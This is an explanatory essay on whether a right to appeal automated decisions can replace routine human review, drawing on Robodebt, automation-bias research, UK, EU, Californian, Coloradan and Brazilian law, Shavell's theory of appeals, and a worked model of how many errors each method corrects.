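# Appeal on Request as a Substitute for Routine Human Review of Automated Decisions

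## What appeal on request is and what it would replace

Appeal on request is a way to control errors in automated decisions. An organisation's software makes a decision, the decision takes effect, and a person reviews it only if someone affected asks. The usual alternative is routine human review, in which a person checks every decision, or at least every unfavourable one, before it takes effect, whether or not anyone objects. Public agencies face this choice when they stop benefits or demand repayment of debts, as do lenders, insurers and employers when they refuse credit, reject claims or turn down applicants. Many laws and policies favour routine review. Critics argue that reviewers catch too few errors to justify their cost, and that a good right of appeal could replace them. However, Australia relied mainly on appeals in Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, and the scheme failed.

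### One stopped benefit, two procedures

Suppose a woman works part-time and receives a monthly benefit that falls as her earnings rise. Each month the benefits agency's software checks claimants against the wages employers report to the tax authority. In March it attaches another woman's wages to her record because the two share a name and a date of birth. Her record now shows earnings too high for the benefit, and the rule in that case is to stop the payment.

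Under routine human review, the match goes to a caseworker first. The caseworker may open the file, see that the second employer is three hundred miles away, ring the claimant and reject the match, in which case the claimant may never learn that her payments were nearly stopped. But a caseworker with forty more matches to clear before lunch may see a large figure from an official source and confirm the stop.

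Under appeal on request, no one reviews the file before the payment stops. The agency sends the claimant a letter, and she has to read it, work out that the agency has counted someone else's wages as hers, find her payslips and ask for the decision to be looked at again. Someone then makes the phone call that the caseworker would have made in March under routine review, and the agency pays the arrears. She goes without the money until then, and if she never asks, the payment is not restored.

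The stop is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces, stops or demands something to the person's disadvantage. It is also an automated decision if software made it without meaningful human involvement, even if a caseworker clicked "confirm" on every match without reading. Appeal on request covers both internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision, and external review, in which a tribunal or another independent body does so.

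Two measures describe how such a system performs. Take-up is the share of people with grounds to appeal who do so. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision in the person's favour. Suppose the faulty match wrongly stopped payments to 100 people, and 20 of them appealed and all 20 won. The overturn rate is 100 per cent, take-up is 20 per cent, and 80 people are still without their money. All 100 stops came from a systemic error, which is a single fault in a rule, data source or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way.

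Contestability is the broader quality of how far a system lets an affected person find out about a decision, challenge it and have it reversed. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about government AI, treats it as a right to know why the government is deciding something and to have a chance to dispute it, in a way suited to the person's capacities. The definition in the Australian government's 2019 discussion paper on AI ethics went further and let people challenge both the use of an algorithm and its output, according to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021). Under that definition, the claimant in the example could dispute the use of the matching programme as well as the wages it assigned to her.

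### Human involvement before a decision, human intervention after it

Routine review and appeal on request both involve a human, and policy documents often fail to distinguish them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The best known of the twenty is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which, with several exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Twelve of the twenty also let someone who has received such a decision ask for a person to inspect it and consider changing it. This is appeal on request, although people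 usually cite these laws in support of routine review. The United Kingdom gave such appeals a larger role in 2025, when it loosened its restriction on solely automated decisions.

Advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, are an example of human review before a refusal. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine learning model to score requests for these advances since May 2022. If a request scores high, the department pauses payment until a caseworker has decided. Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model sent them the case, and the department mixes in control cases so that a referral does not by itself suggest fraud. Software may approve a request, but only a caseworker may refuse one. The median delay is one day. Referred claimants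 must still find more evidence, and the department's own analysis found that the model's referrals of older claimants and non-UK nationals were out of line with the fraud that caseworkers confirmed in those groups.

### The case against checking every decision

Green first objects that policies of this kind require people to do something they do badly. Decades of research describe automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. People fail to act when it raises no alert, and they follow its advice against evidence in front of them. London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores fairly often, but this typically makes their decisions worse. They detain people whom the tool would have released and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.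 Explaining the software's output is a common remedy, but it can make people trust the software more even when it is wrong. Green points out that agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then assign the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than the job they had before.

The second objection is about legitimacy. A human check looks like a safeguard, so it lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing provided they kept their discretion. Green replies that the court was unwilling to trust the score on its own and had little evidence that a judge's involvement made it trustworthy. When Detroit police arrested a man on a false face match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the people who had chosen the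 system escaped blame.

Newer experiments have quantified the first objection. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was right. Some figures contained errors the researchers had planted. Workers caught 82 per cent of slips such as confused digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. When workers had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer and missed more errors, though they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. Caseworkers may perform differently from crowdworkers, but the pattern is a concern for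 benefits decisions, where the damaging mistake may well be a rule misapplied to figures that look correct.

Better software does not necessarily make human review easier. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed with some genuine matches. The volunteers caught false matches, but fewer of those that survived at stricter security settings. A strict setting removes the easy errors and leaves the lookalikes. The volunteers never saw the algorithm's verdict, so deference to it cannot explain the result. The researchers picked the hardest pairs at each setting, so ordinary performance should be somewhat better. Similarly, once an agency has tightened its rule for data matches, the false matches that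 remain are probably the ones that look right on file.

Professional experience does not solve the problem either, at least for discrimination. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany (1,411 people, according to the European Commission's summary) made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one programmed to be fair. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) presents a hypothetical case in which the same trust could deprive someone of a benefit. A caseworker using Avola, a program that supports benefit decisions, misses a failed check against official registers because a program that merely "implements the law" seems unable to make mistakes.

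The closest available figure for the cost of a thorough human check comes from Targeted Case Review, a British programme in which agents review existing Universal Credit claims, request evidence and interview claimants by telephone. The National Audit Office puts spending at about £358 million for 1.151 million claims over three years, or roughly £311 a claim, with each agent completing about one case a day. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that 243,600 claims, 21 per cent of those reviewed, had something wrong, which puts the cost at nearly £1,500 for each faulty claim found. The government evidently thinks this worthwhile. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports an extension to 2031 and a new programme for Pension Credit. But the government measures the return as money saved on overpayments.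 Preventing a claimant's benefit from being wrongly stopped brings the agency no such saving, so the case for assigning staff to that work has to rest on other grounds.

Lighter checks cost far less than full reviews. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates reviews of American food-benefit cases before payment. In one state, experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes per case to check income alone and about seven and a half for a broader check. The simulation assumes that each of a file's twelve parts takes ten minutes to review, at $40 an hour, and that reviewers have an even chance of finding and correcting the errors in each part. A full review therefore takes two hours and costs $80. States lack the staff to do that for every case, but they can review selectively. In the simulation, reviewers who checked AI-flagged discrepancies first,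 starting with the riskiest cases, typically brought a state's error rate below the federal penalty threshold at about a seventh of the cost of using risk scores alone. The detection rates are assumptions, and the simulation measures payment errors rather than wrongful refusals. Still, targeted review is an alternative to appeal on request that the usual comparison with routine review leaves out.

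### What reviewers can do with training and time

Defenders of routine review blame its failures on bad working conditions, and the evidence partly supports them. Beck and colleagues' participants did worst on errors that required knowledge of the rules, which training can supply. Participants who took longer let fewer errors through, after adjustment for other differences between them, though they also rejected more correct figures. People sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, so an agency's choice of reviewers matters. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for instance from requiring reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's output, but notes that training reduces automation bias without removing it.

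Field results have also become less one-sided since Green wrote. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports frequent overrides in several 2025 studies. It also reports that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

The best evidence for the defence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. For families in the treatment group, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 per cent among children in that group, with no overall increase in investigations. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone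 would have. This estimate rests on modelling because no arm of the trial tested the algorithm alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical.

The conditions matter as much as the result. These workers had information that the algorithm lacked, above all the current allegation. They understood what went into the score, discussed each case as a group, and used the score as advice in making a decision rather than checking one already made. A lone clerk confirming a queue of data matches has none of these advantages, and an agency that provided them would have to pay for several people's time on every file. Good routine review is possible, but most agencies don't budget for it.

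### The substitution claim

The claim to test is that, for a given kind of adverse decision, appeal rights plus good design correct as much wrongful harm as routine human review would, at lower cost.

In that sentence, "good design" means at least a notice that people can understand, a challenge that is easy and inexpensive to bring, a reviewer with power to change the result, some protection while people wait, and a way to apply what one appeal reveals to everyone with the same problem. "Wrongful harm" means the losses people suffer when a decision wrongly goes against them, including the weeks without money, so a reversal after six months corrects less than one after six days. It excludes mistakes in a person's favour, which nobody appeals. "As much" compares appeals with routine review as it performs in practice, not with a perfect check. The comparison is between the share of errors that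 reviewers catch and the share that people both challenge and get reversed.

Any estimate of what appeal on request saves has to include the claimant's work, such as finding payslips and waiting on the telephone. An agency that only shifts this work to the public has saved nothing overall. A number of responses to the Australian discussion paper called for a human to review the decision, and Pursuit cautions that this could be more work than a team of people can do. Appeals cost the agency little partly because few people bring them. If those who don't appeal include people with good grounds, the low number of appeals that saves the agency money also leaves harm uncorrected.

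Green's article criticizes routine review but does not support replacing it with appeal on request. Green argues that human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack both the means and the knowledge to use it, and that remedies can be slow. Those who do appeal get another human judging an algorithm's output, with the same weaknesses as a routine reviewer.

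The best answer to that last point is that an appeal can bring in new information. The caseworker in March had a file in which the wages looked genuine, but the claimant knows that she has never worked for that employer. The workers Grimon and Mills studied did well where they had information that the algorithm lacked, and an appellant can supply such information if the reviewer is free to consider it. Lawfare recommends that a person be able to raise any factor relevant to the legal test, including ones the automated process never considered. Whether this advantage makes up for all the people who never appeal depends on the kind of decision.

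A weaker claim, that appeals should supplement review, is much easier to defend, and much of the evidence offered for substitution supports only this claim. Pursuit reports that in 2020 Ofqual, the English exam regulator, used an algorithm to set students' grades with no process for appeal, then dropped the grades after protests. In Houston, teachers who lost their contracts over algorithmic performance scores won a due process case because the vendor's trade secrets prevented them from mounting a meaningful challenge. These cases show what happens when people cannot contest a decision, but they give no reason to think that a right to appeal would have made it unnecessary to check the grades or scores first.

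## Which laws let an appeal right stand in for routine review

Laws on automated decisions differ in when they require a person to act. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions, so a person must take part before the decision is made unless an exception applies. The United Kingdom now lets software make most decisions and requires a person only when someone affected asks. California and Colorado have adopted similar rules. Brazil lets people have a decision reviewed, but a machine may do the review. None of these laws requires an organisation to show that appeals correct as much harm as routine human review would.

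### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Until February 2026 the UK applied its own copy of Article 22, with exceptions where a contract made the automated decision necessary, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The regulator describes the new arrangement as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so a decision from January 2026 still falls under the old rule.

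Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the result.

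The benefits agency in the earlier example could therefore stop the claimant's payment without a caseworker, as long as it told her about the decision and had a person review it if she asked. The reviewer would work for the agency, because Article 22C requires intervention "on the part of the controller", the legal term for the organisation responsible for the data. She would have to rely on other law for external review, such as the right to take a benefit decision to a tribunal. Article 22C does not suspend the decision during the review, so her payment could remain stopped while she waited.

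Companies gain more from the change than public agencies do. An agency could already automate significant decisions where a statute authorised it, and the Data Protection Act 2018 gave the person one month from the notice to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision involving a human. A lender or employer usually had to rely on contract or explicit consent. It can now automate these decisions on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data except recognised legitimate interests, a new ground that covers purposes such as preventing crime. The people affected also gain something, because Article 22C sets no deadline for their requests.

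A stricter rule still applies to special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. Article 22B prohibits a solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or a contract or law allows the decision and using the data serves a substantial public interest. The regulator's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* lists 23 recognised public interest conditions. An agency that fully automated decisions on disability benefits, which depend on health data, would have to satisfy this test before the question of appeals arose.

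Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, on which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. If regulations treated a quick confirmation as meaningful, everyone whose case a clerk had confirmed this way would lose the right to human intervention under Article 22C. Ministers can also add to the safeguards, but they cannot amend Article 22C.

Police forces and other law enforcement bodies work under a separate version of the rules. They may withhold the safeguards where, for instance, telling a suspect about a decision would damage an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The Act therefore requires human review without a request when people cannot appeal because they do not know about the decision.

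### What the British regulator expects of a reviewer

In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention after it. The ICO uses "ADM" to mean solely automated decisions with significant effects, so a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the ADM rules. In effect, an organisation can satisfy the law either by involving a person before the decision or by providing one on request afterwards.

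The right to intervention requires that the affected person be able to start the review, so spot checks do not satisfy it. An agency whose staff re-examine a random sample of stopped benefits may learn a lot about its software, but it must still review the case of each claimant who asks.

The organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month. Someone who is paid monthly could miss another payment while waiting the full month for a reply, or three if the organisation uses the full extension.

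The ICO's guidance also uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for its expectations of how organisations will meet them. A human *must* review the decision and be able to change it. The reviewer *should* have suitable training, see all the original data and consider any new evidence the person supplies. Considering new evidence would be safer as a legal requirement, because an appeal's main advantage over routine review is what the appellant can add. The ICO also expects organisations to monitor the outcomes of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

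All of this comes from a draft dated 31 March 2026, which the regulator had not finalised by mid-November. The regulator's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, said the consultation had closed and gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The final text will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Organisations designing a process now can treat the statute as settled, while the detail about reviewers will probably stay but could still change.

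### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

In the EU, an appeal right cannot by itself make an automated decision lawful. The organisation first needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it at least to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Appeal on request then takes the place of routine review, but only for decisions the exceptions allow.

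Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not cover decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain its own suitable safeguards, which the GDPR does not list. Many automated benefit and tax decisions are authorised this way, so national legislation determines whether a claimant can insist on human intervention.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Governments in the Council of the EU seem to have resisted the change. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop it. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026.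 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The original Article 22 remained in force, and the Commission's version could still return in those talks.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to have certain decisions explained, but no right to have them reconsidered. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, in areas that include public benefits, credit, some insurance and employment. A person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help them appeal if another law gives them that right.

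The original AI Act made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026, but a second part of the Digital Omnibus has complicated that date. The legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 to set fixed dates for a related duty in Article 26(11), which requires telling people that a high-risk system is being used on them. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect depends on when the rules that classify those systems apply. An organisation should check the amended timetable before telling people that they can rely on Article 86.

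### California, Colorado and Brazil

California comes closest to explicitly letting organisations substitute an appeal for another safeguard. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, with compliance due by 1 January 2027, let people opt out of automated technology for significant decisions about them. A business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026), who must have authority to overturn the decision. The appeal helps people only after a decision has gone against them, whereas an opt-out would protect them before any harm occurred. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal because it lets them run one automated process for everyone and use staff only for disputed cases.

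Colorado's new law covers insurance decisions and public benefits, which the California rules do not. It gives people a right to meaningful human review of adverse outcomes but no right to opt out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. The law replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which also contained an appeal duty but never came into force.

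Colorado's law offers human review only "in some cases" and exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decision technology, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so someone who asks for a human review and gets no answer can complain but cannot sue under it. This matters if the organisation relies on that review to catch its mistakes.

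Brazil lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but the organisation may use software to do the review. Article 20 of the 2018 general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), originally provided for review "by a natural person". A provisional measure removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, but the president vetoed the provision on the ground that it would harm start-ups and the supply of credit.

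A second automated review has some value if it uses better data or a different method. But if the agency in the earlier example ran the same match against the same wage records, it would attribute the other woman's earnings to the claimant again. The review could correct the error only if the claimant could submit her payslips and the software could take them into account.

### The argument for a right to contest

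Legal scholars who defend a right to contest argue from the rule of law that people should be able to challenge a decision that significantly affects them, whoever or whatever made it. They extend this to private companies, which now make many decisions that shape people's lives. American policy proposals have mostly favoured measures aimed at the whole system, such as audits and impact assessments. An audit can show that a tool is accurate on average but leave a wrongly refused applicant with no remedy. These scholars acknowledge that challenges may reduce the savings from automation, and that a reviewer who trusts the machine too much may be biased against the person challenging it.

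"The Right to Contest AI" distinguishes four models of contestation and tests them against existing schemes, which show how much the design of the procedure matters. Under the American Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer disputing a credit card charge must write within 60 days of the statement, and the card issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. The law also defines what counts as a billing error, so both sides know what the dispute is about. American copyright law has a similarly detailed procedure for removing material from websites after a complaint. The complaint usually succeeds by default, and it is up to the person who posted the material to object.

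European law specifies less about how challenges work. Under the "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to remove results about them. The search engine then weighs their privacy against the public's interest, and the law prescribes little procedure for doing so. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is even less specific, since it sets out neither the steps of a challenge nor the test for deciding who should win.

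The lack of a test for reviewing a decision matters less where another law provides one. The claimant can point to the benefit rules and show that she never earned the disputed wages. A job applicant with a low automated score has far fewer grounds for a challenge, because no law entitles the applicant to the job. Unless the score used false data or discriminated unlawfully, a reviewer can uphold it just by agreeing with it. Appeal on request is therefore a stronger safeguard for benefits and debts than for hiring, even when the same data protection article covers both.

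### Decisions with a nominal human part

The largest gap concerns decisions that a person formally makes but does not really consider. If a clerk clicks "confirm" without reading the case and the benefits agency treats that as human involvement, it may conclude that it owes the claimant no human intervention under Article 22C, which would leave her with neither routine review nor review on request.

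This already happens in recruitment. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded, in a report quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, that many "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. The employers often did not realise they were doing so, or that the safeguards applied. Interviews with 30 employers cannot show how common the problem is nationally, but the finding suggests that the rules can fail through ignorance as easily as through deliberate evasion.

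Legislators have dealt with the nominal human in different ways, chiefly through the wording that triggers each right.

| Law | What triggers the right | Effect of a clerk who confirms without reading |
|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22C | No meaningful human involvement | The right applies, but the person may have to show that the involvement was not meaningful |
| EU GDPR Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Regulators' guidance disregards token involvement |
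| EU AI Act Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output | The right applies, but only to an explanation |
| California regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The right applies unless the clerk analyses the output and has authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Technology materially influences the decision | The right can apply whether or not a person decided |
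| Brazil's LGPD Article 20 | Decision based solely on automated processing | The organisation can argue that the right does not apply |

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it had only produced a score and a bank had refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Organisations therefore cannot escape Article 22 merely by having one company produce the score and another refuse the loan. Someone must still establish how strongly the bank relied on the score.

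Under the UK's rules for its intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if someone had that opportunity, even if nobody used it.

Colorado's approach is the most useful for someone designing an appeal system, because the right to appeal depends mainly on how much the software influenced the decision. A claimant can see that her payment has stopped, but not how long a clerk spent on her file. An organisation can avoid disputes over how much its staff were involved by offering human review on request for every adverse decision that software materially influenced, including those staff have confirmed.

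## Testing whether appeal can replace review for a given decision

An organisation that wants to replace human review with appeals has to work out, for each kind of decision, whether people who are wronged can appeal and how many of them will get the decision reversed.

### The case for letting people select themselves

The best argument for substitution comes from a theory about courts. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1995) asked why legal systems have appeals when they could spend the money on better trials. Losing litigants often have information about whether the court went wrong, so if they decide when to appeal, the higher court hears mainly cases in which an error is likely. The legal system then pays for extra scrutiny only in the cases people bring, instead of paying for a better trial in every case.

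Routine human review is like the better trial because the agency pays for it in every case. The benefits claimant already knows that the wages on her record are not hers. If everyone in her position appealed and hardly anyone else did, reviewers would spend nearly all their time on real errors.

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, adds that the threat of appeal improves first decisions, and that it costs little when adjudicators decide well to avoid being appealed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) provides some evidence from professional tennis, comparing line calls before and after players could challenge them and have Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, check the call. Officials' mistakes after the change suggest that they tried harder to avoid errors whose reversal forces an awkward ruling on whether to award the point or replay it. So the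 threat of reversal influences people, though partly by changing which mistakes they make. It can influence software only through the organisation that runs it, and that organisation has little reason to fix a fault few people challenge.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that this sorting would not last. If only people with good cases appealed, a rational judge would treat the appeal itself as a sign of error and reverse the decision. People with bad cases would then appeal too. Shavell had suggested that the rules should forbid judges to draw this inference, but Schwartz pointed out that they would still have reason to draw it. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell stood by the assumption that judges decide only on what happened at trial. The problem is less serious where a reviewer can easily check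 what the appellant says, for example by looking at payslips.

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of American appeals fail. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that errors will be more common among appealed decisions than among the rest. If courts erred in one case in twenty and one appeal in four succeeded, appeals would still direct effort to the decisions more likely to be wrong. But the theory doesn't predict that most errors will be appealed, and an organisation needs to know whether they will be before it gives up routine review.

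### Where self-selection fails

The litigant in Shavell's model knows the outcome and estimates the odds of a reversal with a lawyer's help. People affected by automated decisions are often worse placed. For appeal to replace review, they must learn of the decision, recognise that it is wrong, be able to afford a challenge, get a correct answer and be able to bear the wait. The errors must also be separate mistakes rather than one repeated fault. Each of these conditions fails for some common kind of decision.

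A woman cannot appeal against a decision not to show her a job advert if she does not know about it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that women may not realise that a campaign targets only men. Women can also be excluded unintentionally. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites research on adverts for science and technology jobs that advertisers meant to be gender-neutral, but that the platform showed disproportionately to men because women were more expensive to reach.

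Wrongful approvals are also unlikely to be appealed, because the person who receives the decision is content with it and the harm falls on someone else. If a child protection hotline wrongly dismisses a report of abuse, the child cannot appeal and the parents won't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a hotline where the software sometimes displayed a miscalculated risk score. The call workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on their screens. Staff who looked at every call partly made up for a fault that appeals would probably never have exposed.

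A person refused a loan knows about the refusal but seldom knows whether it was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish decisions that misjudge the person from decisions that misapply the lender's standard. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and refuses 100 applicants who each have a true chance of 85 per cent. About 85 of them would have repaid, yet the bank followed its standard in all 100 cases, and no applicant can prove that she is one of the 85.

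Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender, by its own principles, to reverse a refusal. The record may contain a false entry that changes the result, the model may have ignored a fact that outweighs the others, or equally well-supported models may disagree about the applicant. An applicant can supply the first two kinds if she sees what information the lender holds and what it used, but she can't supply the third because she cannot run the other models.

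Even when a fact is relevant, a layperson may find it hard to recognise it as such. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) imagines a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To object, he would have to know how diet, iron, anaemia and his condition are connected. In another of the paper's examples, a mortgage applicant only needs to see that the bank has her debts or income wrong.

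Many small claims are not worth appealing, because a person gains only if the sum at stake, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the value of the money and time an appeal takes. A bank that wrongly charged 100,000 customers a £12 fee would keep most of the £1.2 million, because few people will spend an hour on the telephone for £12. Making appeals more expensive discourages weak cases, but it also discourages poor people with strong ones. Help with the process is a better-targeted remedy, and people subject to algorithmic decisions asked for it in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025).

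People who do appeal may get the wrong answer because neither they nor the reviewer can examine the evidence. For example, in the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a risk score used in sentencing, the defendant could not verify his score, which left little for an appeal court to correct. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers won 1 of the 11 resolved cases in which they had no access to evidence about the system, and 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it cannot show how much access would help everyone else.

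An appeal that succeeds in every other way can still come too late to prevent harm. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for urgent surgery and reverses the refusal a month later, the patient has already gone a month without the operation.

One fault in an automated system can wrong thousands of people at once. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in October 2013. By 2015 it had flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, roughly 85 per cent of them falsely, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Individual appeals would have required some 34,000 people to dispute the same faulty method separately. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent of fraud findings were false. Those claims may have differed from the fully automated ones, but the gap suggests that human involvement prevented some of the harm but left much of it.

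### Counting the errors each method corrects

A decision that meets these conditions reasonably well still needs a calculation. The share of wrongful decisions that appeals correct is:

share corrected = P(understands notice) × P(appeals) × P(overturned)

Each probability covers only people who were wronged by the decision and got through the previous stage. For instance, P(appeals) is the chance that a wronged person who understood the notice appeals. Someone who never received a notice counts as not having understood it. Take-up is the product of the first two probabilities.

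Suppose software makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year and 10,000 of them are wrong. Under routine review, caseworkers spend 20 minutes on each decision, or 33,333 hours a year, and catch 3,000 of the errors (30 per cent). These inputs are invented, though the crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught a similar share of the errors that required understanding the rules.

Suppose that under appeal on request, 70 per cent of wronged people understand the notice, 15 per cent of those appeal, and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed. Of 10,000 wronged people, 1,050 appeal and 840, or 8.4 per cent, get the error corrected. If another 1,800 people appeal against decisions that were right, reviewers hear 2,850 appeals, which take 5,700 hours at two hours each.

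People self-select here as Shavell's theory predicts, since 37 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong, compared with only 10 per cent of all decisions. Each correction takes about seven staff hours through appeal and eleven through routine review. But appeals leave 9,160 errors uncorrected, while routine review leaves 7,000. For appeals to correct as many errors as routine review, about 54 per cent of the wronged people who understand the notice would have to appeal, more than three times the assumed rate.

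The agency could easily misread its own statistics. It would see fewer than 3 per cent of its decisions appealed and fewer than 1 per cent reversed, and might conclude that its software was 99 per cent accurate when the true figure was 90 per cent. Its overturn rate would be 29 per cent, because most appeals would be unfounded. The agency could not use that rate in place of the 80 per cent in the formula, which covers only well-founded appeals.

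These hours leave out the appellant's time, which Shavell includes in the cost of an appeal. If routine checks take none of the claimant's time, appeals lose their advantage per hour once each takes the appellant more than about 75 minutes.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the number of unfounded appeals at 1,800.

| Assumption changed | Errors corrected by appeal | Staff hours on appeals | Appeal rate needed to match routine review |
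|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 5,700 | 54% |
| Everyone understands the notice | 1,200 | 6,600 | 38% |
| Every well-founded appeal succeeds | 1,050 | 5,700 | 43% |
| 30% of those who understand the notice appeal | 1,680 | 7,800 | 54% |
| Routine review catches 10% of errors | 840 | 5,700 | 18% |
| Routine review catches 60% of errors | 840 | 5,700 | Impossible |

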